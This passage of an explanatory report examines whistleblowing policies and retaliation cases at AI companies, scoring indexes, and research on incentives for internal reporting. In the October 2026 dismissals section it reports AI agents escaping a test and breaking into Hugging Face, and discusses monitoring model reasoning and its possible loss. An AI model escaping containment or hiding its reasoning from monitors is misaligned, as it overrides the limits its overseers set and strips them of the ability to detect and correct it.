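AIWI found that OpenAI had "significantly or partially" addressed 8 of the 13, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. It singled out the compliance team's central role, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and deadlines as improvements. Transformer had objected that the old policy sent reports through the legal team that would defend the company in a dispute, and the compliance team's role partly addresses this.

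The count doesn't show how many recommendations OpenAI met in full, or whether AIWI caused the changes. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI described its findings as preliminary and planned to ask OpenAI about practices that the policy's text leaves out.

OpenAI's policy offers no appeal when a reporter and the company disagree, and no way for the reporter to take a concern directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It doesn't explain how independent the compliance team is from the legal department, HR and executives, or indicate that anyone measures how well the system works. Only the EU appendix says OpenAI needs a reporter's consent before sharing her identity more widely.

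AIWI also found no commitment in the policy to several things that California now requires, including monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but an employee can't tell from the policy.

Enforceability may be the hardest gap to close. AIWI says that a US employer's internal policy usually gives staff no legal rights unless it clearly states that it does, and that standard employment contracts often rule this out. If OpenAI broke its promise not to retaliate, an employee would have to rely on a whistleblower statute, if one covered her report. Anthropic's policy describes internal reports about the RSP as legally protected, but AIWI couldn't tell which law that referred to.

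For these reasons AIWI advises people with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before they report internally. It cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, but 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same group of people, reporting internally first would go with about six times the risk of retaliation:

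(95 / 75) / (5 / 25) ≈ 6.3

The figures don't describe the same group, so the true ratio could be quite different. I'd still expect some difference, because an employer can only punish someone for a report it knows about, and it knows about internal reports. The figures are a good reason to get legal advice early but a weaker reason to avoid internal reporting, which is usually the quickest way to get someone to run a test.

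### The scores in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scores each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items. It draws most of them from ISO 37002, the EU directive and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and adds some about AI safety. Each item gets a score from 0 to 10, and an item with no information gets 0. The latest scores, published in July 2026, use public documents and survey answers collected up to 3 June.

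Anthropic scored highest with 5.7, followed by Google with 5.6, OpenAI with 5.4 and Meta with 4.7. xAI scored 1.0, Alibaba Cloud and the French company Mistral each scored 0.5, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. A zero means the institute found no information, so the company may still have a channel.

The differences between the top three scores are too small to be meaningful. The institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy says staff can communicate with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. The overall score is the average of five group averages, and this item is one of eight in its group. Raising the item's score to 10 would add 0.25 (10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5) to OpenAI's total, bringing it to about 5.6, level with Google.

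Assessors also disagree about the same policy. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no commitment to a separate process in the policy.

A company can also lose points by publishing its policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 10 each for protecting people who go to the media responsibly when other channels fail. All three had said in the survey that they broadly protected external disclosure. By the 2026 edition, Anthropic had published its policy and OpenAI had published a new one, and their scores had fallen to 0 and 5 respectively. Google, whose detailed policies are still private, kept its 10. The most likely explanation is that the assessors could now check the wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies but still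 had to rely on Google's own account.

The institute assesses transparency separately, which should offset some of this. But its standard for praise has been low. In December 2025, according to Fortune, its president, Max Tegmark, cited Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. Google had answered the survey in detail, but its policy was no more public than before.

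The most useful result may be that no company got any points for measuring how well its system works, having an outsider certify it, or watching for retaliation for at least 12 months after a case. Across all the items on governance and quality, the only score above zero was a 10 for Meta's training.

### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories. The campaign divides openness into levels. At Level 0, a company discloses only that it has a policy and how to contact the hotline. At Level 1, it publishes the policy. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. AIWI asks every company to reach at least Level 1.

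AIWI argues that publishing a whistleblowing policy does not put a company at a competitive disadvantage, because the policy contains no trade secrets. Publication also lets applicants read the policy before they take the job. Companies outside AI routinely publish theirs. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

One company responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, which doesn't name the company. When the Future of Life Institute asked Meta why its policy was private, Meta replied that all staff could read it and that the code of conduct summarised it. That doesn't explain why outsiders can't read the full policy. A company might reasonably fear that a former employee would quote its promises in court, but employees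 may want the policy made public for that very reason.

The case for publishing results is stronger, but when there are few reports, the results could help people identify who made them. A company with 5,000 staff might receive about 50 reports a year, few of them about dangerous models. If its annual summary listed one safety report and said it was upheld, the people involved would know which one it was, and colleagues might try to guess who had made it. The company could avoid this by giving totals for several years together, or by publishing only the overall number of reports and retaliation complaints.

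### The skipped test at OpenAI

Suppose the engineer who can't find the biological weapons test works at OpenAI and reports the problem through the Integrity Line.

Her report fits both of OpenAI's processes. A breach of the Preparedness Framework is a safety concern. But skipping a required test may also violate SB 53, and a violation of law counts as misconduct even if it was unintentional. She could improve her chances of a formal investigation by writing that she suspects a violation of law, though the compliance team could still classify the report as a safety concern.

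In that case, the team would ask whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. That question makes sense if managers had knowingly accepted results from an earlier model, but less so if somebody forgot the test, because then nobody made a decision. And if the team concluded that managers had made a legitimate business decision, it might close the matter without correcting the summary's public claim that the test had taken place.

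An OpenAI employee who reported skipped tests wouldn't know when to expect an answer, because the company states its 30-day deadline only for misconduct reports. She might not get a retaliation check either, because skipped tests aren't among OpenAI's examples of qualifying cases. She couldn't appeal the outcome inside the company, though she could go to the California Attorney General at any time.

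### The skipped test at Anthropic

At Anthropic, she could start more easily by asking informally whether the RSP required the test for this model and whether anyone had run it. Results from another team would settle the matter without an accusation. But if the answer was vague, she would have to file a report to start the formal procedure, and the person she had asked could probably guess who filed it. An employee who may want to report anonymously later should probably ask her first question through the hotline too.

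The published policy would clearly cover a missing test that the RSP required. It is less clear whether it would cover the false safety summary. If Anthropic treated the summary as a breach of the RSP, the same procedure would apply. Otherwise, the summary would fall under a policy that she, as an employee, could read but outsiders couldn't assess.

Her report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer unless she asked for someone else. It would be hard to choose without knowing who approved the launch. The officer would be reviewing his own decision if he had approved it, but otherwise he might be the person best able to get the test run that week.

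Anthropic publishes no deadline for replying to an employee who files a report, although California's rule on monthly updates should apply if the law covers her report. Directors should eventually learn of her report through the quarterly update, which OpenAI's policy doesn't promise for a safety concern. But they may not hear her side, because their account may come from the executive who handled the report.

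At either company, she would still have to guess her chance of being punished. She put it at 10% if she reported under her own name, and neither company publishes figures she could use to check that estimate.

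## What has happened to AI company employees who spoke up?

AI companies publish no figures on retaliation, so their staff have to judge the risk from the few cases that reach the news. Most of those cases come from OpenAI, and in most of them the company and the employee disagree about why the employee left.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its AI became more capable. OpenAI asked him, like other departing employees, to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He refused, even though he could lose shares he had already earned. AIWI puts their value at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

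Criticising a company is usually safer after you leave, because it can no longer dismiss you, but OpenAI's agreements removed much of that safety. The engineer in the skipped-test example keeps quiet because of a 10% chance of losing $2 million. Kokotajlo had good reason to think he was giving up about that much for certain, and few people would do the same. AIWI cites an estimate that the agreements bound more than 500 former employees.

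The agreements became public in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then acknowledged that the departure papers had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation" and said the company was changing it, according to Vox. He also said that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he hadn't known about it, though company documents with his signature contained similar terms. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares or hold most of them to the promise. Kokotajlo had challenged the company, but it backed down only after the press reported the story.

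That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from talking to regulators, a dispute summarised in Improve the News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns*. The whistleblowers alleged that staff had to give up their right to government rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded legally protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit paperwork. The SEC rarely confirms whether it is investigating a company, so other employees learned little from the complaint about whether a regulator would act.

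OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide whistleblowing channels. In a letter, U.S. senators asked whether the company followed those practices itself.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies (11 of the 13 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks, and to set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

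According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members. The two-month-old hotline sent reports to OpenAI's own staff, so it didn't meet the request for a channel to regulators or an independent body.

Six of the letter's 13 signatories signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda signed by name as a current employee of Google DeepMind, and AIWI lists him as working there. His case is mildly reassuring for DeepMind employees who want to sign a general letter, but it offers little evidence about what would happen to someone who reported a specific breach.

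Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the letter for giving few details of what the signers had seen. The signers had a reason, since one of their complaints was that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. But without more detail, outsiders could not judge how serious the problems were.

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

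### Two disputed dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In April 2024 OpenAI fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

Aschenbrenner gave his side two months later, and *OpenAI #8*, thezvi's commentary on the company, goes through it. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to board members, and HR gave him a formal warning for sending it. Investigators later questioned him about his loyalty to the company. He said the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything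 sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI denied that his security concerns, including those he took to the board, had led to his departure. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company may punish a small breach by someone it already finds difficult while overlooking the same breach by others. To tell whether that happened here, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI had treated other staff who shared similar documents.

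In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee and was unrelated to her concerns. She denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

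They also stress that her dismissal came within weeks of her objections. The timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an executive whose job is to review product launches probably objects to them often, and a dismissal for any reason could easily fall within weeks of an objection.

### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, helped investigate. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed them both, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

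All three had been open about their worries, including that people would lose the ability to monitor AI models. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, so a person reading it may notice a model planning something it shouldn't. The researchers feared that new designs would let models reason while writing less of it down. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Wang had signed an open letter in which more than a thousand AI company employees called for slower development. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

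The fullest account of how three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs is a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times also published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. It suspected the three researchers of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research.

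Some contact with Greenblatt was legitimate. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, to examine the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Balesni said OpenAI had also authorised him to discuss the monitoring proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the version he sent.

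In September, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings and dismissed them.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment to the Journal |
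|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets | As for Korbak |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked for her old access to be removed, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

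OpenAI said in a public statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had discussed, and said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ, the company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. OpenAI has not published the details, and Korbak said it gave him nothing in writing. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

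In the podcast episode *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that the reasons look like pretexts because they were weak and different for each person, even though the meetings took place at the same time. But a single leak inquiry can easily turn up different breaches by different people, and holding the meetings at the same time stops anyone from warning the others. OpenAI's comment about Wang is harder to explain. If OpenAI had no problem with her access to the inbox, it has given no specific public reason for dismissing her, though it may have objected to something she did with the emails.

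OpenAI had reason to protect the internal design of its models, since rivals would learn a lot from it. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but it still tells its own staff not to share model designs with them. An investigator can't check that automatically deleted messages were harmless, but those messages might also have cleared the researchers. Korbak called the auto-delete setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

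The case also shows that a personal device offers limited protection. An employer may later ask to see an employee's own phone, and refusing could look suspicious.

### What followed the dismissals

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that until the previous week staff could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult independent experts. Now employees were "unclear on where they stand", according to the extracts in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

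The evidence that colleagues became more afraid is mostly second-hand. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, but people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm their fear publicly. Thezvi noted that OpenAI staff had offered no comment on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, or they may have left the matter to the press office, as many companies ask staff to do.

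Koch (2026), who leads AIWI, wrote the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. They complain that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. When Forlini (2026) asked OpenAI about the dismissals for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company did not link them to the evaluator METR and said it had found a "pattern of misconduct".

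On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman. They asked him to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns. They gave him until 13 November to answer.

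The lawmakers' letter also describes a case that drew less attention. Citing the New York Times, it states that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Catching an attack is much easier after studying it, but the result suggests that the two employees had asked for something useful. The case showed colleagues who heard about it that a correct warning might change nothing.

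OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, although the researchers had feared it would use their dismissal to drop METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule helps keep mistakes and secrets out of the published reports, but an employee who tells an assessor about a skipped test can't count on the public hearing of it. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that Wang had already worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors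 what's really going on".

### Why the truth may not matter to colleagues

Colleagues see that someone spoke up and then lost her job, but they rarely see the evidence for the dismissal. Their beliefs therefore depend on how likely they think such a dismissal is at different kinds of company.

Suppose the engineer with the missing test thinks there is a 20% chance that her company is vindictive and an 80% chance that it is fair. A vindictive company would dismiss 30% of the people it knew had reported something. A fair one would dismiss 5%, because some people who report problems also break rules. Her estimate of the risk of reporting under her own name is then:

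0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

Now the company dismisses three outspoken researchers. Suppose she thinks this is three times as likely at a vindictive company as at a fair one. Her belief that the company is vindictive rises to:

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8) ≈ 43%

Her estimate of the risk rises from 10% to about 16%. Her chance of being identified and dismissed after using the anonymous channel would rise from 3% to 4.7%. That is above her tipping point of 4%, so she wouldn't use even that channel.

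The engineer can't tell whether the researchers leaked secrets or did nothing wrong, so the result is the same either way. OpenAI could change her mind by publishing its evidence, but it says it generally keeps employment matters private. Publishing details of a leak could also confirm the leaked secret, and the company might be sued over any errors. Thezvi suggests OpenAI has another reason to stay quiet, because the specific explanation it gave Aschenbrenner made the company look worse.

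Even an engineer who fully believes OpenAI's account may become more cautious. According to that account, three people whose work involved outside safety experts lost their jobs over how they handled information. If she doesn't know exactly what they did, she can't be sure she won't do the same. Her safest response is to talk less to outsiders, including the auditors OpenAI wants her to talk to.

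### Resigning in public

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

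Many of his colleagues seemed pleased. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote approvingly in a staff chat that Coxon "took the group chat public". Some staff at the leading companies began urging their executives to pause development. That Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

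Coxon's posts probably contributed to this, but the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed people across the industry. It is also hard to say how much the companies would have done without him, or how much they have done since.

His experience is a poor guide for someone who wants to keep her job. Anthropic couldn't dismiss him because he had already left. Anthropic also says its agreements don't stop people from disclosing safety risks. And he gave a general opinion about the industry, whereas an employee who publishes evidence that her company skipped a particular test may have to reveal confidential information and could face a lawsuit. Colleagues could learn more from how Anthropic treats the two employees who agreed with him and stayed.

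### Cases at other companies

AIWI has published six case studies of named whistleblowers in AI and big tech, including Kokotajlo, and the outcomes vary widely. Shane Jones told Microsoft, and then regulators and the public, that the company's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft changed some safety features, and Jones still works there. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and then faced surveillance and sanctions. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed.

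Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in 2020 after the company asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She had set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Thousands of people signed a letter supporting her, and Google later reorganised its AI ethics work.

Three of the six have founded organisations that work on AI accountability. This may encourage people who would like such a career, but it doesn't show that the founders could have returned to their old careers. AIWI wrote the case studies from public sources and didn't ask the companies for their side.

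One of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases closely resembles the engineer's. In April 2025, people inside OpenAI told journalists that the company had cut safety testing from months to days and had run some tests on earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. They got the issue into the news without giving their names, but readers couldn't judge how well placed they were to know.

### What insiders say privately

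Nearly all well-known cases involve someone losing a job, but employees may worry more about the "subtle, indirect consequences" that one insider expected. Others told AIWI they didn't understand or trust their company's official channels. A manager who stops inviting someone to meetings won't make the news, so public cases can't show how common subtle retaliation is. AIWI's interviews can't show it either, because people with a bad experience are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblower support group.

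AIWI is now running a larger survey with Coventry University and has promised a report. It has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to say what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI tries to catch impostors by asking about details that only insiders should know. Its privacy promises are a little confusing. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" on the survey page but also says there that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Employees who have read about OpenAI's leak investigations might well notice the difference between the two statements.

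In a survey by the marketing agency Movchan, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, according to *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). Asked why, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares. The 82% figure is a poor estimate of silence about danger, because it would include someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated product demo, and because "AI workers" is a much broader group than the staff of the companies that build the most capable models.

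### The reports that never became news

Between April 2024 and October 2026, at least five people at OpenAI are publicly known to have raised safety or security concerns and then lost their jobs. They are Aschenbrenner, Balesni, Korbak, Wang and the safety executive. Nobody outside the company knows how many others raised similar concerns and kept their jobs. The share of people who lost their jobs after speaking up would be a third if there were ten others, but only 0.5% if there were 1,000.

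If more than 125 people raised comparable concerns, five dismissals would put the risk below the engineer's 4% tipping point. There could easily have been that many, since OpenAI says that critical debates about safety happen there every day. Some of the five dismissals may also have been unrelated to speaking up. But the company may have dismissed other people who never went public, and the 4% figure doesn't account for milder punishments.

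Knowing of a few good outcomes could change the engineer's beliefs a lot. On the figures above, employees who report a concern keep their jobs 95% of the time at a fair company and 70% of the time at a vindictive one. One case of someone keeping their job would change her beliefs little. But if she knew of ten, and they were independent, her belief that the company was vindictive would drop from 43% to about 3%, and her estimate of the risk of losing her job would fall from 16% to about 6%. With an anonymous channel, the risk would be below 2%, and she would report. But ten of her coworkers may have reported concerns and kept their jobs without her knowing.

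## How can a company convince employees that reporting is rewarded, not punished?

Treating people who report problems well won't convince other employees that reporting is rewarded if they never hear about it. Most of what employees know about their company's attitude to criticism comes from smaller events, such as how their manager reacted the last time someone asked an awkward question about a launch.

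### What employees go by

An employee may see dozens of these exchanges for every formal report she hears about, and each one is evidence of whether the company is vindictive. Suppose she thinks a manager at a vindictive company is three times as likely to snap at a colleague who questions a launch date as a manager at a company that isn't. Seeing one outburst then raises her estimate of the probability that her company is vindictive from 20% to 43%, as much as the dismissal of three outspoken researchers did in the earlier example. If the manager instead delays the launch and thanks the colleague, her estimate should fall.

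Employees also look at what happened to people who reported before, though they hear mostly about the cases that ended badly. They notice whether anyone learns the outcome of a report. If an employee's friend reported a problem and heard nothing back, both of them will probably assume that the company ignored it, even if the company fixed the problem within a week.

A company can correct that last belief with little effort. It can tell the reporter what it did, and tell everyone else what has changed without mentioning a report. For example, it could announce that nobody may publish a safety summary until someone has checked that each listed test has a result on file.

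Employees who believe their company rewards ethical conduct are more likely to report misconduct. Case IQ's *Should Companies Offer Incentives to Internal Whistleblowers?* cites a 2011 US survey of people who had seen misconduct. Of those who held this belief, 72% reported what they saw, compared with 57% of those who didn't. Only about one person in 20 said money would motivate them. People who like their employer may give favorable answers to every question, so the 15-point gap probably overstates the effect of rewarding good conduct.

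### Why a promise is weak evidence

Nearly every large company promises not to retaliate. Suppose all fair companies make this promise and 95% of vindictive ones do too. When the engineer reads it, her belief that her company is vindictive falls from 20% to:

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 19%

The company's promise lowers the employee's estimate of her risk of dismissal only from 10% to 9.8%, because a vindictive company could make the same promise just as easily and break it without anyone finding out.

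In September 2016 regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million because staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. Former employees then told CNN that the bank had fired them after they called its ethics line. One of them, Bill Bado, had called the line and emailed human resources in 2013 about orders to open fake accounts. The bank dismissed him for lateness eight days after the email.

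Wells Fargo said it did not tolerate retaliation. But a manager can punish someone for complaining by enforcing a rule that many people break, such as one against lateness, only against that person. Colleagues will see only that someone who was often late lost his job. One Wells Fargo manager reported suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics line, and lost his job in 2010. In 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered the bank to reinstate him and pay him about $5.4 million. Any employees waiting to see how his case turned out had waited seven years for that order, and the bank said it would appeal.

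Official protection doesn't necessarily remove the fear of retaliation. Since 2007, Canada has had a commissioner to protect federal employees who report wrongdoing. Yet public servants in focus groups still said that fear of retaliation and a belief that reporting was futile were among their main reasons for staying silent, according to the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner's *The Sound of Silence* (2019).

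### Boeing's Speak Up system

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress ordered a review of the company's safety culture. An expert panel conducted the review for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and published it in February 2024. Boeing had an internal reporting system called Speak Up, and it prohibited retaliation. But the managers who decided an employee's pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate her safety concern. The panel found that this made employees hesitate to report.

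Boeing says it has since made Speak Up more confidential and now keeps employees who file reports informed about their cases. It also said that submissions in the first two months of 2024 were more than 500% higher than a year earlier. The increase is weak evidence that employees trust the system, because a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight on 5 January, which gave them another reason to look for problems and report them.

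At a Senate hearing that June, a senator asked Boeing's then chief executive, Dave Calhoun, how many people the company had fired for retaliating against whistleblowers. He said that such firings happened but that he didn't have the number. That number would have been more useful to a worried employee than the growth in submissions.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressured a colleague to sign off a 737 MAX that the colleague, who approved aircraft on the FAA's behalf, thought fell short of the standards. The alleged violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024, so they are weak evidence of whether Boeing's later changes worked.

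### Can reassurance backfire?

A company might try to make its promise more convincing by specifying what retaliation it forbids. James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault tested this on 68 graduate auditing students, in an experiment described in the American Accounting Association's *Emphasizing protections against retaliation inhibits whistleblowing, new research suggests*. The students read about an auditor who discovers that the partner supervising her project has broken professional rules, then rated from 1 to 9 how likely she was to use the firm's hotline.

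Half of the students read only a short description of the hotline, which said reports were anonymous. The other half also read a ban on retaliation that listed threats, harassment, loss of job or promotion, and other harms. Students who saw the list gave an average rating of 5.09, compared with 5.97 for those who didn't, and thought reporting was about 25% riskier for the auditor's career. Wainberg's explanation, in Hellegaard (2016), *Words To Assure Protection for Whistleblowers Can Evoke Fear*, is that a list of protections also lists what can go wrong.

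The experiment was small, and the students were guessing what someone else would do. The longer text also included advice to report any retaliation to a direct supervisor or to human resources. Because the wrongdoer in the story was the supervising partner, that advice may have been more alarming than the list.

Wainberg and Perreault still think companies should say that they forbid retaliation, but they suggest leaving out vivid descriptions of it and publicising cases in which reporting went well. Employees who suspect retaliation do need the detail, however, to know whether something like exclusion from meetings counts. A company could state the ban in one sentence on the page where people file reports, and keep the definitions and examples in the full policy.

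Promising employees protection from retaliation can also make them more willing to report. In a study covered by Insurance Journal (2015), Cynthia Guthrie and Eileen Taylor asked 283 adults to imagine working for a company that seemed to be committing fraud. The half who read such a promise were significantly more likely to say they would report. The effect depended largely on whether they trusted the company, so a promise seems to help least where employees most fear retaliation.

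### Do internal rewards help?

The same experiment tested financial rewards. A third of the participants could earn a percentage of their salary for reporting, another third a percentage of the fraud, and the rest nothing. The offers made no significant difference. The researchers then offered everyone a much larger sum, and only the participants who had been offered money at the start became more likely to report. Taylor thinks the first offer had turned a moral question into a financial one. If so, staff at a company that starts with a small bonus may consider it too small.

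Guthrie and Taylor (2017), in *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay*, gave 295 US adults one of four scenarios, with a high or low threat of retaliation and with or without a cash reward. When the threat was low, a reward increased trust in the company, which in turn increased the intention to report. Rewards had no significant effect on trust when the threat was high. Employees may see a cash offer as insincere if their company is known for firing critics.

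*Examining Incentive Contracts for Whistleblowing Intentions* (Barros, 2024) reviewed 35 papers on incentives and found that about three quarters of the results on cash rewards were positive. This count gives a small survey the same weight as a careful experiment and combines rewards from employers with rewards from governments.

In an experiment, Brink, Lowe and Victoravich varied whether a company paid for internal reports and whether the evidence of fraud was strong or weak. Participants could also report to the SEC, which pays for tips. Overall, they were more inclined to report internally than to the SEC, but the company's reward did not significantly increase their intention to report internally. They were most willing to go to the SEC when the evidence was strong and the company offered a reward. The reward made them less willing to do so when the evidence was weak. Paying for internal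 reports could therefore fail to keep serious cases in-house.

The conditions attached to a reward also affect whether people report. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, 2017) tested incentive programmes that reward only reports of fraud above a minimum size, and found that they can in some contexts lead to less reporting than no programme at all. A person who sees a smaller fraud may conclude that nobody wants to hear about it. An AI company that paid only for reports of catastrophic danger might likewise hear less about missing paperwork, which is how the engineer's case began.

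### Punishing silence

A company could also penalise employees who know about a problem and keep quiet. *The Effect of Incentive Framing and Descriptive Norms on Internal Whistleblowing* (Chen, Nichol and Zhou, 2017) compared rewards for reporting with penalties for silence in a laboratory, and varied how strongly participants believed that other people usually report. Penalties increased reporting more than rewards did when that belief was stronger.

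Zhou explains that a penalty for not reporting implies that reporting is part of the job, while a reward implies that it is optional. People reported most when there was a penalty and they strongly believed that others report.

On the earlier figures, the engineer's expected cost of reporting under her own name exceeds her expected gain by $120,000. If she thought she had a 6% chance of being dismissed for keeping quiet, and so losing $2 million in shares, that gap would disappear. A duty to report would also let her tell her colleagues that she had no choice.

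But the result depends on people believing that their colleagues report, and staff at AI companies rarely see anyone do it. A penalty also gives people who hesitated a reason to hide what they knew, because an engineer who waited a month to report would have to admit to a month of silence. A vindictive manager would also gain another rule to enforce selectively. A milder rule, under which staff must report a missing safety test but aren't penalized for reporting late, would keep most of the benefit.

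### From the laboratory to the office

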